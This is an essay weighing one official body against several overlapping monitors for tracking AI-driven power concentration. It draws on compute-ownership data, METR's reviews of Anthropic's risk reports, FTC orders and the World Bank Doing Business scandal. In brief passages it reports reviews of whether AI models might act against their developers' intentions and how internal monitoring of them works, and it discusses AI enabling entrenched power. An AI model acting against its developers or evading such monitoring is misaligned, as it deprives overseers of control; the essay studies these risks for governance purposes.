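# One official monitor or several overlapping ones for tracking the concentration of power through AI

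## What an AI power monitor would track, and who does so now

AI power concentration is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) lets one actor or a small group gain power that others cannot effectively contest. The actor can be a company, an official or a state. Governments track inflation and unemployment through public bodies that collect and publish figures on a schedule, and some researchers want to track power in the age of AI in a similar way. A monitor is a body that regularly collects evidence on a subject and publishes findings, whether or not it can enforce anything. Whoever sets one up for AI power has to choose between one official body and several independent ones that cover the same ground. The choice depends partly on what there is to measure and who already measures it.

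### Power and its concentration

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs borrow from the sociologist Max Weber and treat power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. They call concentration extreme when AI lets one actor or a small group severely disempower most people in a way that nobody can later contest or reverse. They divide this into acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment.

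Acquisition covers the ways an actor gains power through AI. A country or laboratory may get better models than everyone else by building a lead slowly, by pulling ahead suddenly once AI systems begin to improve themselves, or by stealing or seizing somebody else's systems. It may own the chips and data centres that others need. It may also add AI to an advantage it already has, as a government does when it equips its security services with AI. Disempowerment is the use of this power against other people, for example through a coup, mass surveillance, the replacement of paid labour, military coercion or control over what a population reads and believes.

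Entrenchment makes concentrated power last. Heads of state and company chiefs have always needed generals, officials or senior executives, any of whom could turn on them. Ordinary people have had some bargaining power because rulers needed their work and military service. Stead and Hobbs argue that loyal AI systems could weaken both constraints.

By definition, nobody can undo entrenchment, so a monitor that detected only entrenchment would publish too late to help. The useful signals have to come from acquisition and early forms of disempowerment. Most of the numerical data is also about acquisition, especially of hardware.

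### One indicator: who owns the computing capacity

Training and running advanced AI takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so an obvious candidate for an indicator is the share of the world's AI computing capacity (or "compute") held by the largest owners. Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes data on AI trends, measures capacity by converting each type of chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, based on peak speeds. By this measure, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world total in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024.

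Companies rarely say how many chips they buy, so this is an estimate, and how good it is depends on who releases what.

Some of the data are public. The large technology companies report their total capital spending, which in 2025 came to about $110 billion at Microsoft, $90 billion at Google and $72 billion at Meta. Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute, tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, and put it at slightly over 50% for the quarter ending in January 2026. Epoch AI combines these statements with estimates from financial analysts, which takes considerable judgment. Analysts' figures put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Holding that share constant implied that Nvidia chips made up a falling part of Meta's spending in 2025, during an AI building boom, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share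 to about 13%, which is a sensible correction but not the only possible one.

Other data exist only because a company gave them voluntarily. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI is the only leading AI developer that has directly disclosed its capacity over time. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. For its rival Anthropic, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. That would be roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Growth late in the year, cheaper chips or an error in the memo could explain the gap, and Epoch AI widens its margins of error to allow for a mistake in the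 memo.

The companies keep the rest private. They do not publish the AI portion of their capital spending, and they mostly do not publish their chip purchases. Google and Meta also do not reveal how they divide their capacity between their AI laboratories, cloud customers and other products such as advertising. As a result, Epoch AI can only estimate that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has between about 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Google presumably knows the number, but an outside monitor would probably learn it only through compelled access, meaning data that it obtains by legal right. The EU AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, has some powers of this kind. An order to Nvidia might identify many of the smaller buyers whom Epoch AI has to group as "Other", but it would not show who holds the chips that smugglers have brought into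 China.

Even with better data, a monitor would have to decide what to count. For the same indicator, Epoch AI elsewhere gives the five companies about two-thirds of the world's compute, up from around 60% at the start of 2024, so the rise looks more certain than the exact share. Stead and Hobbs attribute over two-thirds to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone. If all five hold 71%, that would leave almost nothing for Meta and Oracle, which is hard to reconcile with the billions of dollars that both spend on Nvidia chips.

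Ranking companies by the AI compute they use gives a different order from ranking them by the compute they own. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, although it rents nearly all of it, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore hardly appear in a ranking of owners, while OpenAI comes narrowly first among the leading developers by use. Governments are hard to find in either ranking. Epoch AI's "China" category means companies in China, and the "sovereign AI" projects that governments outside the United States support, which made up about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, seem to belong mostly to companies. A state that rented compute to watch its citizens would not appear among the owners.

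### From one indicator to an index

Compute is a resource, and having a resource is different from getting one's way with it. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose a measure that takes account of the difference. They follow the political scientist Robert Dahl, for whom power was a relation between two actors: A has power over B insofar as A can make B act differently than B otherwise would. For each pair of actors the index would record six things, which Kim and colleagues write as a vector:

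*power of A over B = (bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)*

Suppose A is a technology company and B is a university. The bases are the company's resources, such as money and compute. The means are how it uses them, such as funding research or hiring away staff. The scope is the part of the university's behaviour that the company can affect, such as its choice of research topics, and the degree is how much the company changes the probability of a given choice. The costs are what the company gives up to exert the influence and what the university gives up by going along with it.

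Kim and colleagues start with four groups of actors: academia, civil society, the technology sector and government. Their monitor would produce a power profile for each actor, a set of scores for each pair of actors, and a written report on the detail that the scores leave out. They do not want to eliminate all disparities in power, since a government, for example, arguably ought to have more power than a company to make rules. They also concede that the components of power may not be measurable on a common scale. If one actor has more money and another has better legal means, ranking them requires someone to decide how much weight each component gets.

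Kim and colleagues offer a framework with example indicators but no measurements. A standard handbook from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre sets out ten steps for building a composite indicator, and they concentrate on the first, the theory. To choose indicators, they recommend the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's views between rounds, until the answers stop changing.

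They leave some questions to the experts, including who should do the measuring and reporting. They would prefer a mixed group from academia, industry, government and civil society, ideally within an established project such as Stanford University's AI Index. All four groups would then help measure themselves, which would bring in knowledge that outsiders lack but also create an obvious conflict of interest.

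As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have built the index, though several newer projects measure parts of the same subject. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traces ties between companies and calculates their concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of all participants' squared shares, which equals 1 when one participant has everything. Compute and hardware score highest, at 0.054, followed by AI models at 0.036. Dividing 1 by a score gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce it, which is about 28 for models, far from a monopoly. The scores are based on ties rather than sales, so they can't be read as market shares. The trend is more informative, with concentration rising between December 2022 and June 2026 even as the number of companies grew.

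*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) studies power over information across 77 countries and seven AI systems. It finds that the AI systems' citations are more concentrated than readers' attention, both by news outlet and by owner. When users ask in a country's own language, the systems cite state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets of the same size. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2026) presents an AI Pluralism Index with pilot results for AI providers. The index draws on the providers' published material, outside assessments and interviews with experts. It is a working index, but it rates how pluralistic the providers' practices are, so a provider could score well while gaining power over everyone else.

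### Who monitors AI today

Many organisations already monitor AI, but most track what models can do. Several governments have AI institutes that test models. Britain's AI Security Institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit, as Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The EU AI Office can act on its findings. Nonprofit evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models before release by agreement with the developers, and evaluators complain that access is inconsistent and lasts days rather than weeks. Universities also publish indices. Stanford's AI Index rates countries on factors such as research, infrastructure and policy, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index rates developers on 100 indicators of openness.

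International organisations come closer to the subject of power, but piecemeal. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, and UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* covers countries' unequal capabilities and vulnerabilities. The OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards, which logged a group of articles on the concentration of compute in May 2026. The entry, OECD's *Analysis Warns of AI Infrastructure Concentration Risks* (2026), notes that no specific harm has yet occurred. An AI system wrote that summary, and the OECD does not present it as an official view, so it is better evidence of what the monitor picks up than of the risk itself. A separate OECD report finds strong concentration of compute, data and skills, but also real competition among developers of large language models.

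Schwab and colleagues provide the most detailed count of official bodies. They read laws, guidelines, strategies and bills issued up to 30 July 2026 in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union. They did not cover the United States, China, defence or national security. They found 144 bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI, most of them ministries (53) or sectoral regulators (33). Only nine are dedicated AI regulators, and five of those have no enforcement powers.

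They also checked who is responsible for detecting breaches of the 127 prohibitions they found on AI uses, capabilities or outcomes, and 56% of the prohibitions do not specify anyone. Six jurisdictions (the EU, Taiwan, Japan, the United Kingdom, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) name a monitor independent of the regulated party, always an older body such as a court, a police force or a procurement ministry. Eleven jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or an equivalent, but none of these institutes has a duty to monitor breaches of AI prohibitions.

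Official monitoring of power is even sparser than official monitoring of breaches of AI rules. Among the provisions on risk assessment, five cover the concentration of power, compared with 21 each for cyber risks and fundamental rights. The nearest thing to an official power monitor in the sample is probably the UK Competition and Markets Authority, which committed in 2024 to monitoring partnerships in the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. Schwab and colleagues found a similar gap in the reporting of serious incidents, where each company or agency reports on what it controls and no body is responsible for combining the reports.

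### The terms of the choice

A single official monitor is a body that a government or treaty creates and whose findings are officially recognised. If it announced that five companies owned 71% of the world's compute, legislators and companies would base their arguments on that number. A polycentric network consists of several monitors that make decisions independently, track some of the same things and take account of one another. Three of them might publish different figures for the companies' share, and each would have to explain why its figure differed from the others.

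The organisations at work today do not yet form a network of overlapping monitors, because they mostly track different things. METR tests models and Epoch AI counts chips, and neither could take over from the other. They lack redundancy, which means having more than one monitor able to detect the same thing, so that detection continues if one is lost. If Epoch AI stopped publishing, commercial analysts could in principle continue its data series on compute, but they publish only part of their research.

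A monitor is captured when those it watches control its findings through money, appointments, threats or access. For example, a company that voluntarily discloses its computing capacity could withdraw that access if it dislikes a monitor's conclusions, which gives a monitor with no other source a reason to keep its conclusions mild. Survivability is the ability of monitoring to continue after one or more monitors have been closed, silenced or starved of resources. A captured monitor may keep publishing for decades after it has stopped being useful, with the approval of those it watches.

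The difficulty underlying the whole dispute is that a monitor may have to watch the government that hosts it. Stead and Hobbs count governments and heads of state among the possible holders of concentrated power. Yet a monitor needs a legal home, and it can compel access only if a state grants and enforces that right. States have tended to exempt themselves where it matters most. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and Schwab and colleagues found comparable exemptions across their sample. They left this whole field out of their count because governments often do not publish the rules there, so an outsider cannot tell whether a rule is secret or does not exist. An official monitor might therefore have the right to inspect Google's chip records but not to ask what its own government's intelligence service does with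 AI. An independent monitor without legal powers could not demand either kind of information.

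## The case for one official monitor

The case for a single official monitor rests on four claims. Most of the data that would show how concentrated AI power has become are private. Only a legal order can reliably make companies and agencies hand them over. Governments are more likely to act on a finding if they have already recognised its source. And when one body has the job, people know whom to hold responsible if it misses something. If these claims are right, there is good reason to prefer an official body to a collection of volunteers, who cannot issue orders and have no duty to look at anything in particular.

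The fullest comparison of the two arrangements concerns AI governance as a whole. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked whether a single global institution should oversee AI policy, drawing on the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. They concluded that political power and efficiency favour centralising, while slowness, brittleness and the difficulty of getting many countries to accept strict rules count against it. Policy coordination and "forum shopping", in which a government or company takes its business to whichever institution suits it best, could favour either arrangement. The paper is about institutions that make rules, whereas a monitor only publishes findings, so some of these points apply less well to a monitor.

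### What a monitor can see by consent

Nobody appears to have monitored the concentration of power through AI from inside a company, so the best evidence on access comes from a related subject. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent part of 2026 assessing Anthropic's models and research with the company's permission.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a full internal version and a redacted public one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, assesses the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers read the internal version but had no other access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, though mainly because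 the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. They were not confident that the company's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and those examples led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably. This supports the claim that important evidence is private, but METR needed no legal power to obtain the evidence or to report that it mattered.

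METR's work on the speed of AI research bears more directly on power, since a company whose AI accelerates its own research could pull ahead of everyone else. The two versions of the August report differed on this too. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the public version described a significant speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research, while the private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was defensible, but it hid how close the estimate was to 2. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers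 agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

For a longer assessment, METR placed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The public got METR's conclusion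 and a list of the kinds of evidence behind it, including estimates of algorithmic progress, but could not check whether the evidence supported the conclusion.

Another episode is more relevant to monitoring power. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the project. METR could report this but could not require Anthropic to go ahead. It also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. That pressure makes monitoring by consent vulnerable to capture.

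Monitoring by consent has worked better elsewhere. In an earlier review, published in May, METR (2026) used non-public material and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the company's conclusion but called the evidence for it inadequate, and expected Anthropic to revise its public report. Four rival companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. They redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where METR noted it in the text.

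The terms are also improving. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools in October 2026. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic cannot veto what they publish and can demand redactions only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the November assessment, which METR had begun in August, Anthropic still had the right to redact anything non-public.

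Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and compute is the first thing that most monitors of AI power would ask about. A company may well give access to people who study whether its models are safe, since it wants to know that too, but it has much less reason to help somebody show that it is becoming too powerful.

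### What the law can compel

An official body could compel companies to hand over information. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide details of their partnerships with one another. US law lets the FTC do this without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that the big cloud companies had variously obtained shares of the developers' revenue, some rights of consultation and control, and commitments that the developers would spend much of the invested money on the investor's own cloud services. Journalists had reported parts of this, but the FTC's staff could read the contracts. Although it was a one-off study, it is probably the closest any government has come to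 monitoring AI power with compelled access.

The EU AI Office has standing power to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission can fine a developer that withholds them or supplies incorrect information up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the AI Act ties these demands to checking compliance with the Act, which does not forbid a company from owning most of the world's computing capacity. A monitor of power concentration would need a law that authorized it to ask about power, or at least about compute and ownership.

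In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) call for a national body with the independence and authority to produce missing evidence about police use of AI and to decide when responsible use is possible. They point out that police forces once had to commission purpose-built tools, a process that involved defining the task and measuring errors. A force that prompts a general-purpose model can skip those steps, so checking safety becomes optional. Relins and Birks are concerned with whether AI is fit for police work rather than with who holds power, but their reasoning applies to some extent here too. Companies can build their products without measuring their own power, so in some cases nobody will compile the figures unless someone has the authority to demand them.

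The monitor must be allowed to publish data as well as obtain it. Statistical offices generally compel firms to answer their surveys and promise not to reveal any single firm's figures. Many offices suppress a total when one or two firms account for most of it, since each could subtract its own number and estimate the other's. These rules are sensible for a survey of bakeries, but under them a monitor of AI power might be able to publish the five largest owners' combined share of compute but not Google's or Microsoft's alone. The more concentrated the market became, the more the monitor would have to suppress. The FTC faces a similar limit, since it may not publish trade secrets.

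A monitor that knew everything but could publish only its verdict would be in roughly the same position as METR in November. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on evaluators in this way. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which has no settled methods of measurement, and she argues that nobody can develop standards when the evidence is hidden and the public has only an expert's opaque judgment. Her objection is weaker for compute, because people broadly agree on how to count chips, but it applies strongly to an index of power, whose weights are a matter of judgment. Legal compulsion would greatly increase what the official monitor knows, but the public would benefit fully only if the same law specified which figures the monitor had to publish.

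### Whether governments act on a recognised finding

Cihon and colleagues give trade as their main example of what a central institution can do. The World Trade Organization (WTO) has so much authority that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Cihon and colleagues contrast this with environmental policy, where institutions have worked against each other. For years the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. But the WTO's authority comes from binding rules, which a monitor would not have.

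The World Bank's Doing Business index is a better comparison, because the Bank had no power to make anyone act on it. From 2003 the Bank published data on how easy each country's regulations made it to run a business, such as the number of days it took to register a company, and it soon began ranking countries on the results. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) found that the ranking drew far more attention than other measures of the business climate, that governments changed regulations in response to it, and that some reorganised their bureaucracies to do so. They also found, in an experiment, that the rankings affected how American portfolio managers felt about investing in a country. India's government ran a campaign across several ministries to improve its ranking, and the country rose from 142nd place in 2014 to 63rd in 2019.

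No single piece of this evidence is conclusive. Governments that wanted to deregulate anyway had an obvious reason to cite the ranking. But the reorganisation of ministries is hard to explain unless officials cared about the ranking itself. On balance, there is a strong case that an official index can change policy without enforcement.

It may not change policy for the better, however. In *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015) compared the index with surveys of firms and found that how long procedures should take under the rules had little to do with how long they took in practice. A government could rise in the ranking by rewriting rules that few officials followed. AI companies could also change their position without changing much in practice. If an official monitor ranked them by the compute they owned, a company could appear smaller by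 selling its data centres and renting them back. OpenAI already rents nearly all the compute it uses.

The index ended in a scandal over its data. In June 2020 people inside the Bank reported irregularities, and the Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. WilmerHale's report, released by the Bank in September 2021, found that China was due to fall to 85th place in the 2018 edition until staff changed its data and put it back at 78th. The firm concluded that they had done so under pressure from the office of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from Kristalina Georgieva, then its chief executive. The Bank was negotiating a capital increase at the time, and its leaders expected China to play a key part. The report also found improper changes in favour of Saudi Arabia in the 2020 edition, which it linked to the country's importance to the Bank, including the advisory projects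 it was paying for.

Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund, said she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role. The Fund's executive board examined the matter in October 2021, decided that the information it had seen did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly, and kept her in office. The Bank had already abolished the index.

The index's influence probably helped make it worth manipulating. A government gains nothing by rising seven places in a table that nobody reads, and Chinese officials would hardly have complained about their rank in one. The manipulation also depended on the Bank needing money from the governments it ranked, and on the people who negotiated for that money having authority over the people who compiled the data. An official AI monitor would probably face greater temptation on both counts. If its findings could trigger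 a competition case, a difference of a few percentage points might be worth billions of dollars to a company, whereas Epoch AI's estimates have no legal consequences. If the monitor belonged to a government, it would depend for its budget on one of the actors it was supposed to watch.

### Who is responsible when nobody notices

If AI power became concentrated today and nobody had warned of it, it would be hard to say who was at fault. Most of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues counted don't specify who should detect breaches, and Epoch AI could stop counting chips tomorrow without breaking a promise. If a body had a legal duty to report, legislators could summon its head, ask why it had missed a merger or a secret data centre, and change its leadership or powers.

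There is also a practical argument for one monitor, because a company can gain power through several areas of law at once with no regulator seeing the whole. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how AI law has split into data protection, product safety, consumer protection, competition and national security, without a shared account of causes or of who is responsible for what. The paper favours a polycentric design, with checks and balances between people, states, companies and AI systems, but its account of this split also supports the case for a single monitor.

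Cost is another reason to prefer a single monitor. Cihon and colleagues note that separate institutions must each hire scarce machine-learning experts, and that poorer countries and civil society groups cannot afford to take part in them all. METR needed the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks to assess one question at one company. A dozen monitors repeating such work would quickly run short of experts, and the companies would tire of answering the same questions.

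However, legislators can only blame a monitor for missing something if they find out that it did. Doing Business published its altered ranking of China more than two and a half years before insiders reported irregularities internally. If only the official monitor has the data, others may learn of its mistakes only from a whistleblower or after the harm is done. An official who expects to be blamed for a missed warning may also issue too many warnings, or word them so vaguely that they could never be proved wrong.

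### An official body without legal powers

The United Nations already has an official body that reports on AI to every government. The General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation. Their mandate is to assess the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI by bringing together existing research. The panel is supposed to produce an annual summary that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. It published a report in July 2026, the month of the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, and a brief in September.

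The panel cannot compel anyone to give it data, so it can repeat Epoch AI's estimate of Google's compute but cannot check it against Google's records. It is also not allowed to study military uses. Its official status could still be useful where the evidence is public but disputed, since governments that distrust an American nonprofit may accept a panel they appointed themselves, but it adds little where the evidence is secret.

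Cihon and colleagues would probably have expected this. They describe a trade-off between breadth (how many countries take part) and depth (how much each has to accept). For example, the negotiators of the Paris climate agreement limited its legal obligations so that the American president could join without the Senate's approval. A treaty that gave inspectors a right to see chip records would require far more of countries than the UN panel does, and those with the most to reveal would have the most reason to stay out.

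It would also be slow. The Kyoto Protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Nineteen countries needed eight months in 1947 to agree on tariff cuts of 26%, while the trade round that began in 1986 took 91 months to reach cuts of 38% among 125 parties. Cihon and colleagues add that talks tend to be hardest when a few states have much more at stake in a technology than the rest, or know much more about it, and both are true of AI. They conclude that a well-designed central body could be valuable, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than having none. A failed institution uses up political attention and blocks the way for better ones. *Fragmentation and the Future*, a later version of their article that also considers human-level AI, keeps this conclusion.

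A national monitor avoids most of these problems, because one legislature can create it and one country's courts can enforce its orders. Its reach depends on which country creates it. The five companies that own most of the world's AI compute are all headquartered in the United States, as are Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. An American monitor could therefore compel companies to disclose far more of the important data than any other country's monitor could.

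### An official body that answers to someone it should watch

The main objection is that the American government is itself one of the actors that a monitor of AI power would need to watch. Its conduct in 2026 illustrates the problem. In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any intention to create a licensing requirement. On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

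The government may have had good security reasons for each of these steps, but together they increased the state's own power through AI, because officials gained an early look at the strongest models and a say in who could use them. The public can't easily judge how officials use that power. In early November the administration was still declining to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). It makes sense to keep test questions secret, because companies could train their models to pass them, but secrecy is harder to justify for the framework's general terms. Outsiders need those terms to tell whether officials treat a friendly company and a critical one alike.

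The framework shows that compelled or near-compelled access can make a government more powerful without making anyone else better informed. It isn't an example of a failed monitor, because nobody designed it to monitor power or inform the public. If the monitor of AI power were an office in the same executive branch, the president could direct what it examined and released. A government can also interfere with a monitor's numbers without shutting it down, as Argentina's did with its price index.

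Companies could also capture the monitor. Cihon and colleagues warn that a central institution gives lobbyists a single target, and cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 influenza pandemic. But they also argue that powerful actors can afford to send representatives to every forum while smaller ones cannot, so having many institutions does not guarantee against capture.

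Supporters of an official monitor reply that it can still be independent. A legislature can give the monitor's head a long fixed term, let the executive remove the head only for serious misconduct, set the budget several years ahead and fix publication dates in law. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, has some similar protections. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss the head alone. The office reports to Congress, can demand records from the agencies it audits and can sue those that refuse. On this view, Doing Business failed because it was badly designed, and other monitors can avoid the same mistake. Its staff worked under the same executives who were asking China for money, and a separate board and budget would have removed at least that source of pressure.

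The reply is good against ordinary political pressure, but it has two limits. The first is national security. The Government Accountability Office cannot sue for records of activities the president designates as foreign intelligence, and a legislature would probably write a similar exception for an AI monitor, even though government use of AI for surveillance is one of the most important things to monitor.

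The second is that a statute protects a monitor only while others enforce it. The law that created the FTC allows a president to remove its members for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025, two months after the agency had published its study of AI partnerships, President Trump dismissed both of its Democratic members without alleging any of these grounds. Even if the study played no part in the dismissals, they showed that the agency was less independent than its statute suggested. It had come closest to monitoring AI power with data that companies were compelled to provide. Statutory independence is therefore most useful early on, while legislators and judges can still defend the monitor against a president or a powerful company. A government that had already used AI to free itself from legislative and judicial constraints could ignore the statute.

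## The case for several overlapping monitors

People who favour a polycentric network assume that any one monitor, even one well protected by law, may close, be captured or miss something, and they want monitoring to continue when that happens. They draw mainly on American research from the 1960s and 1970s. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom studied places where many authorities governed side by side, and Martin Landau argued that duplication could make government more reliable. They were writing about ordinary public services, and their arguments apply to monitors of AI power only if the monitors do not all fail for the same reason.

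### Order without a single centre

American reformers of the 1950s wanted to merge the cities, counties and special districts that overlapped in every large metropolitan area, because they thought the overlap was wasteful. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren disagreed in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). They called such an area polycentric because it had many centres of decision-making that were formally independent of each other. They treated whether the centres worked well together as an empirical question. The centres could form a coherent system if they took one another into account, for example by competing, signing contracts or taking disputes to a court. This definition allows for central bodies, so a polycentric network of AI monitors could include an official one.

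In the early 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested the idea in Indianapolis by comparing suburbs that had their own small police departments with similar neighbourhoods patrolled by the much larger city force. The small departments generally did as well or better. Later studies of other metropolitan areas had similar results for patrols and emergency calls, but large organisations had an advantage in specialised services such as crime laboratories. Monitoring AI power probably involves both kinds of work. Many groups can look for new data centres in satellite images, but inspecting a company's chip records requires legal authority and specialised staff.

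Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) examined fisheries, irrigation systems and other shared resources that local people had managed for generations without a central authority. She found that in the ones that lasted, the monitors were users themselves or answered to the users. Harré's *From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives the example of Maine's lobster fishery, where groups of fishers defend informal territories. They warn intruders first, then interfere with their traps, and eventually destroy their gear or exclude them. This works partly because fishers can see each other's traps and lose money if they ignore cheating. Ordinary citizens can't see what runs inside a data centre, and each has little reason to investigate. The research on commons is good evidence that people can monitor each other without a central body, but it comes from conditions that are mostly absent in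 the case of AI power.

### Landau's defence of duplication

Landau, a political scientist, opened *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) with a flight on which the rudder developed a fault. The pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft and landed safely. Landau attributed this reliability to redundancy, at a time when public administration treated overlap between agencies as waste. He relied on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown in 1956 how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts by feeding the same information to several identical machines and accepting the majority's answer.

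Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) recounts Landau's conclusion that reliability grows much faster than the number of spare parts, which keeps the cost manageable. In a streamlined organisation, by contrast, every step has to work, so a process with 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time succeeds only 37% of the time. An official monitor must obtain data, interpret them, keep its budget and publish. If each of those four steps succeeded 95% of the time, the monitor would do its job about 81% of the time.

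Landau also thought that overlap helps people notice mistakes. *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (Acquisition Talk, 2021) quotes his argument that an organisation with the fewest possible parts could not detect error at all, and gives rocket launches as an example. The US Defense Department paid an average of more than $400 million per launch and had little way of knowing that this was too much until SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million.

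In one small example from the monitoring of AI power, Stead and Hobbs's figure for compute differs from Epoch AI's. Readers can spot the mismatch only because both published a figure. If an official monitor published the only one, readers would have nothing to compare it with.

### Polycentric monitoring in the AI literature

Recent papers on AI governance use the word "polycentric" for several different arrangements. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites Elinor Ostrom's work on water and fisheries and suggests that AI governance may come to resemble finance or food safety, where no single authority controls the rules. That is mainly a prediction about rule-making, and it doesn't establish whether there should be more than one monitor.

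*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) warns against concentrating oversight in "a single fragile layer" and recommends spreading it across developers, organisations that deploy AI, regulators, civil society and the public. However, it gives each group a different job instead of having several groups do the same one. Developers test their models and regulators enforce standards, so if the regulators fail, nobody else enforces the standards.

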